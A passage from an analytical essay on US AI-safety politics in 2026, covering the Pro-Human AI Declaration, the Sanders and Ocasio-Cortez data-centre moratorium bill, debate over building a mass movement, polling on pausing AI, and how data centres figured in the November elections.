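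The institute's allies had more success agreeing on a text. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, contains 33 principles. Most would shape how AI is built and used, such as those on liability for developers, protection for children, data rights and labels on AI-generated content. One repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence from the institute's 2025 statement. PauseAI, ControlAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative Institute for Family Studies all signed. So did Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Meredith Whittaker, who has dismissed existential risk as a ghost story.

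Whittaker's signature is less surprising given that someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy gives up nothing by agreeing to prohibit it, and gets 32 other principles in return. Only people who expect to build superintelligence or benefit from it would lose anything from the prohibition, and few of them belong to this coalition.

The name "pro-human" also helps the camps act together. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), describes a "growing pro-human movement". Hardly anyone would call themselves anti-human, so unions and churches can join without accepting the label "doomer" or "anti-AI". But a reader can't tell from the name which part of AI the movement wants to halt.

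### Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data-centre bill

The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced in March, would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress passed laws with three kinds of protection:

- The government would review AI products before release for threats to working families' health, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity".
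- Workers would share in the wealth from AI, and policies would prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres would create union jobs, receive no subsidies and leave household bills and the climate no worse off, and the communities affected could refuse them.

The first condition alone covers much of AI ethics and AI safety. The bill's findings cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe people out, the 2023 pause letter, and several executives' predictions of job losses.

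*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Companies could still train new models in their existing data centres and make progress with better algorithms, but they would be limited to roughly the computing power already installed in the United States. Even if Congress met all three conditions, the moratorium would continue until a new law explicitly ended it, which makes the bill closer to a ban than to a pause.

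The definition of a data centre is broad too. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts with densely powered or liquid-cooled equipment. A scientific supercomputer could meet the second test without running any AI.

Sanders and Bannon are closer on chip exports than their speeches suggest. Sanders's bill would stop exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, and China almost certainly has none that guarantee union jobs and let residents refuse a data centre. Both men would therefore stop selling these chips to China at first, though the bill would allow sales to resume if China passed similar laws.

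Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic cosponsors. She spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", but her examples were surveillance by immigration authorities, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. The summary in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) says the bill would protect "long-term economic and social stability", where Sanders's summary says "the future of humanity". The difference may be ordinary editing, but someone who supports the bill out of fear of human extinction would have reason to notice it. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* reported in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

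### Should AI safety build a mass movement?

The simplest argument for a broad movement is that AI safety has few supporters willing to march. Howell Township, Michigan, has about 8,000 residents. On 23 September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting there about a data centre, roughly as many as either march attracted in a far larger city. The planning commission's vice-chair said it normally got "like three people". More than a hundred of those who came spoke against the project, and the meeting went on past 2 a.m.

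Some supporters also argue that moderation has failed. The California bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would mostly have required safety plans, audits and whistleblower protections, and the large companies still opposed it. These supporters reason that if companies will fight even a mild bill, safety advocates lose little by asking for more and need voters' support to achieve anything.

Anton Leicht disagrees in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay he wrote in 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks the arguments about loss of control are too complicated to sustain a mass movement, so organisers would have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those concerns, he argues, are easier to campaign on and would gradually take over the movement.

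Leicht's second argument is that a mass movement struggles to change its demands, while useful safety policy has to change with the technology. Members commit themselves to something specific and feel betrayed when it changes. His example is a pause at GPT-4's level, which he says would already have been unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. But nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk, so leaders of an AI safety movement would find it hard to justify a new demand.

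Leicht also thinks a movement would damage support that AI safety already has. He argues that the Senate's 99–1 vote against banning state AI laws mattered because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If wealthy safety donors had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as a paid imitation of a grassroots campaign. He would prefer narrow groups that speak for young people, workers or artists on their own issues. He points to Encode as a model, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

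Events since then support part of this. While Sanders and Bannon were calling for much stronger laws, House leaders were planning a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would shield households from electricity costs caused by data centres. A politician could vote for the bill and tell angry constituents that Congress had acted, even though it would make no AI model safer. This closely matches Leicht's warning that lawmakers can satisfy a demand for "AI regulation" with measures that do nothing for AI safety.

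His prediction about demands has not held up as well. PauseAI dropped the GPT-4 threshold within a year and kept growing, though it is small enough that a few leaders can rewrite its policy. The accusation of astroturfing also came without a mass movement, since David Sacks used "Doomer Industrial Complex" to describe donors and think tanks.

Leicht's alternative also has a weakness, because a group that represents artists can win a copyright law but has no obvious reason to use its influence to push for a treaty on training runs. Even if other groups organise around narrow issues, someone still has to campaign on loss of control.

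Allies on one issue can be opponents on others. In a North Carolina Democratic primary in March, a super PAC led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, the challenger Sanders had endorsed. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed California bill, ran for Congress against Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

### What should safety advocates say about water?

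Data centres are a good test of whether the alliance can work, because people in AI safety and local campaigners can want the same building stopped for different reasons. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water. An analysis by the climate news site Heatmap found that water is also the most common reason for local opposition cited in press reports.

Some AI safety advocates think the complaint about data centres' water use is greatly exaggerated, and Understanding AI agrees. Data centres use little water compared with factories, farming or leisure, though even a modest user can strain a small town's supply. But a campaigner who repeats the general claim while believing it false is misleading people, and AI safety depends heavily on the public trusting its experts about a danger nobody can yet see.

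Correcting the claim can also backfire, because residents who have just been told they are wrong about water may decide that AI safety people are on the companies' side. The easiest solution is to campaign on complaints that both groups believe. One is that data centres use a great deal of electricity, and utilities sometimes pass the cost of new infrastructure on to all their customers. Another is secrecy, which residents can object to whatever they think about water or extinction.

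This would make the alliance more honest but wouldn't make it last. Once residents have stopped the data centre near them, they may lose interest in AI. The company can then try to build somewhere else, and if it succeeds, safety advocates will have gained little.

### "Slow", "pause" and "prohibit" in the polls

Americans have become rather pessimistic about AI. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, 26% of registered voters viewed it favourably and 46% negatively, and 57% thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026). In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Quinnipiac's comparison with the previous year found that 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough "to regulate the use of AI", up from 69% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). These answers don't show that people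 want AI development stopped, since someone who wants a hiring program tested for bias would also say the government should do more.

Questions about stopping or slowing AI are harder to compare because pollsters have worded them in several ways, and Fox News notes in its AI poll that question wording and order can influence results. The table includes Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), two polls by the Future of Life Institute, the more recent being *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), and a poll result that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from social media.

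| Poll | What people were asked to support | Until when | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks | Stronger regulations are in place | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | No development of superintelligence | Scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64% |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | A prohibition on superintelligence | Someone proves it safe | 69% |
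| Poll quoted by Mowshowitz, autumn 2026 | Slowing or stopping AI development | Not stated | Nearly 80% |

The last result combines two demands, so that 80% could include both Amodei, who wants AI to slow down, and Stop AI, which wants an end to AGI. The pause in Verasight's question would end once Congress passed stronger rules, even if nobody had shown that the new systems were safe, so PauseAI can't count all of the 67% as supporters of its own demand.

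A question's wording can also influence the answers. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed the pause, which may have made it sound more respectable. The institute, which campaigns for the prohibition, asked people in February to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Their answers show which position they prefer, but people who had never thought about superintelligence still had to choose.

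Support is about the same in the first three polls, although their demands are different. Many people may be expressing a general wish for caution and paying little attention to the conditions. This is only a guess, because the polls have different samples and dates. A pollster could test it by randomly splitting one sample into thirds and asking one third about slowing, one about pausing and one about stopping the same kind of AI.

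### Do the same people fear job losses and extinction?

The American pollster David Shor published figures on both worries soon after Coxon's resignation, and Mowshowitz reproduces them. Among voters, 80% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within five to ten years, and 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival".

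If both figures come from the same sample, some people must hold both beliefs, because the figures add up to more than 100%.

80% + 64% − 100% = 44%

So between 44% and 64% of voters both expected job losses and thought AI might threaten humanity's survival. Even at 44%, more than two-thirds of those who worried about survival also expected job losses (44 ÷ 64 ≈ 69%). This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that reading about extinction does not reduce people's other worries.

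Shor's figures are still only part of an answer. Future job losses aren't quite a present harm, and the figures don't cover discrimination or surveillance, which AI ethicists study more. The wording on survival is also very weak, since a person can think it likely that AI *could* pose a threat and still put the chance of extinction at 1%.

Most voters seem to have these worries but give them little priority. Shor ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues by importance, about the same as crime, although its importance had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Few people with so little interest in AI are likely to know that AI safety and AI ethics are separate fields, or that PauseAI and Stop AI disagree. Even at the London march, the people Transformer's reporter asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon hadn't been following it.

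### What did the November elections show?

Voters chose limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) says voters also wanted "a pause on AI development itself". He points to Texas, where Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium on data centres and unseated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. In New Hampshire, the Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, adopted the same demand and won re-election. Krueger also cites national polls in favour of a pause.

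He has a stake in this reading. He and his organisation, Evitable, want an indefinite international moratorium, and he co-wrote a plan for carrying it out. Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. He says a moratorium on data centres isn't enough, so a vote against a data centre is at best indirect support for his plan.

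Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC allied with the Democrats, reads the results more cautiously. It describes itself as "not anti-technology" and wants rules and accountability. Shaunna Thomas, speaking for the group in Holzman's interview *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, describes focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa in August and September. Participants were generally open to using AI themselves, but everyone expressed some concern about the pace of development. They objected most to data centres built specifically for AI. Thomas concludes that the public sees slowing data centres as a way to slow AI in general.

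She and Krueger agree on this point, though she asks for guardrails and he asks for a halt. Her evidence comes from a few focus groups, which can't represent the country, and the alliance was using them to choose messages for Democrats.

Exit polls partly support both of them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed having a data centre in their community, while people who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Opposition to data centres is therefore connected to opinions about AI and isn't only about noise or bills. This doesn't show that people who dislike AI want companies to stop training it.

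The exit polls provide much less support for the idea that AI decided the elections. Voters ranked the economy as their most important issue and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). The same two issues ranked highest in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, in which about four in ten voters wanted to express opposition to Trump (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). In its analysis of how the Democrats won, CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". These results are compatible with more than half of voters calling data centres a major factor, because voters could name as many factors as they liked.

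The best evidence against Krueger's reading is how Republicans voted. Most told CBS News they opposed a data centre in their area, but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Hinojosa was a Democrat running in a good year for Democrats, so she might have won without mentioning data centres. Krueger names two winners who supported a moratorium, but he would also need to count the candidates who supported one and lost.

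The ballot measures are better evidence of what people want, because voters could vote on data centres without choosing a party. Those votes show that people in dozens of communities wanted fewer or smaller data centres near them, but none of the measures covered training runs, superintelligence or chips. Thomas says it "remains an open question" how to use data centres to slow AI, and that people in her focus groups had mixed opinions of specific policies.
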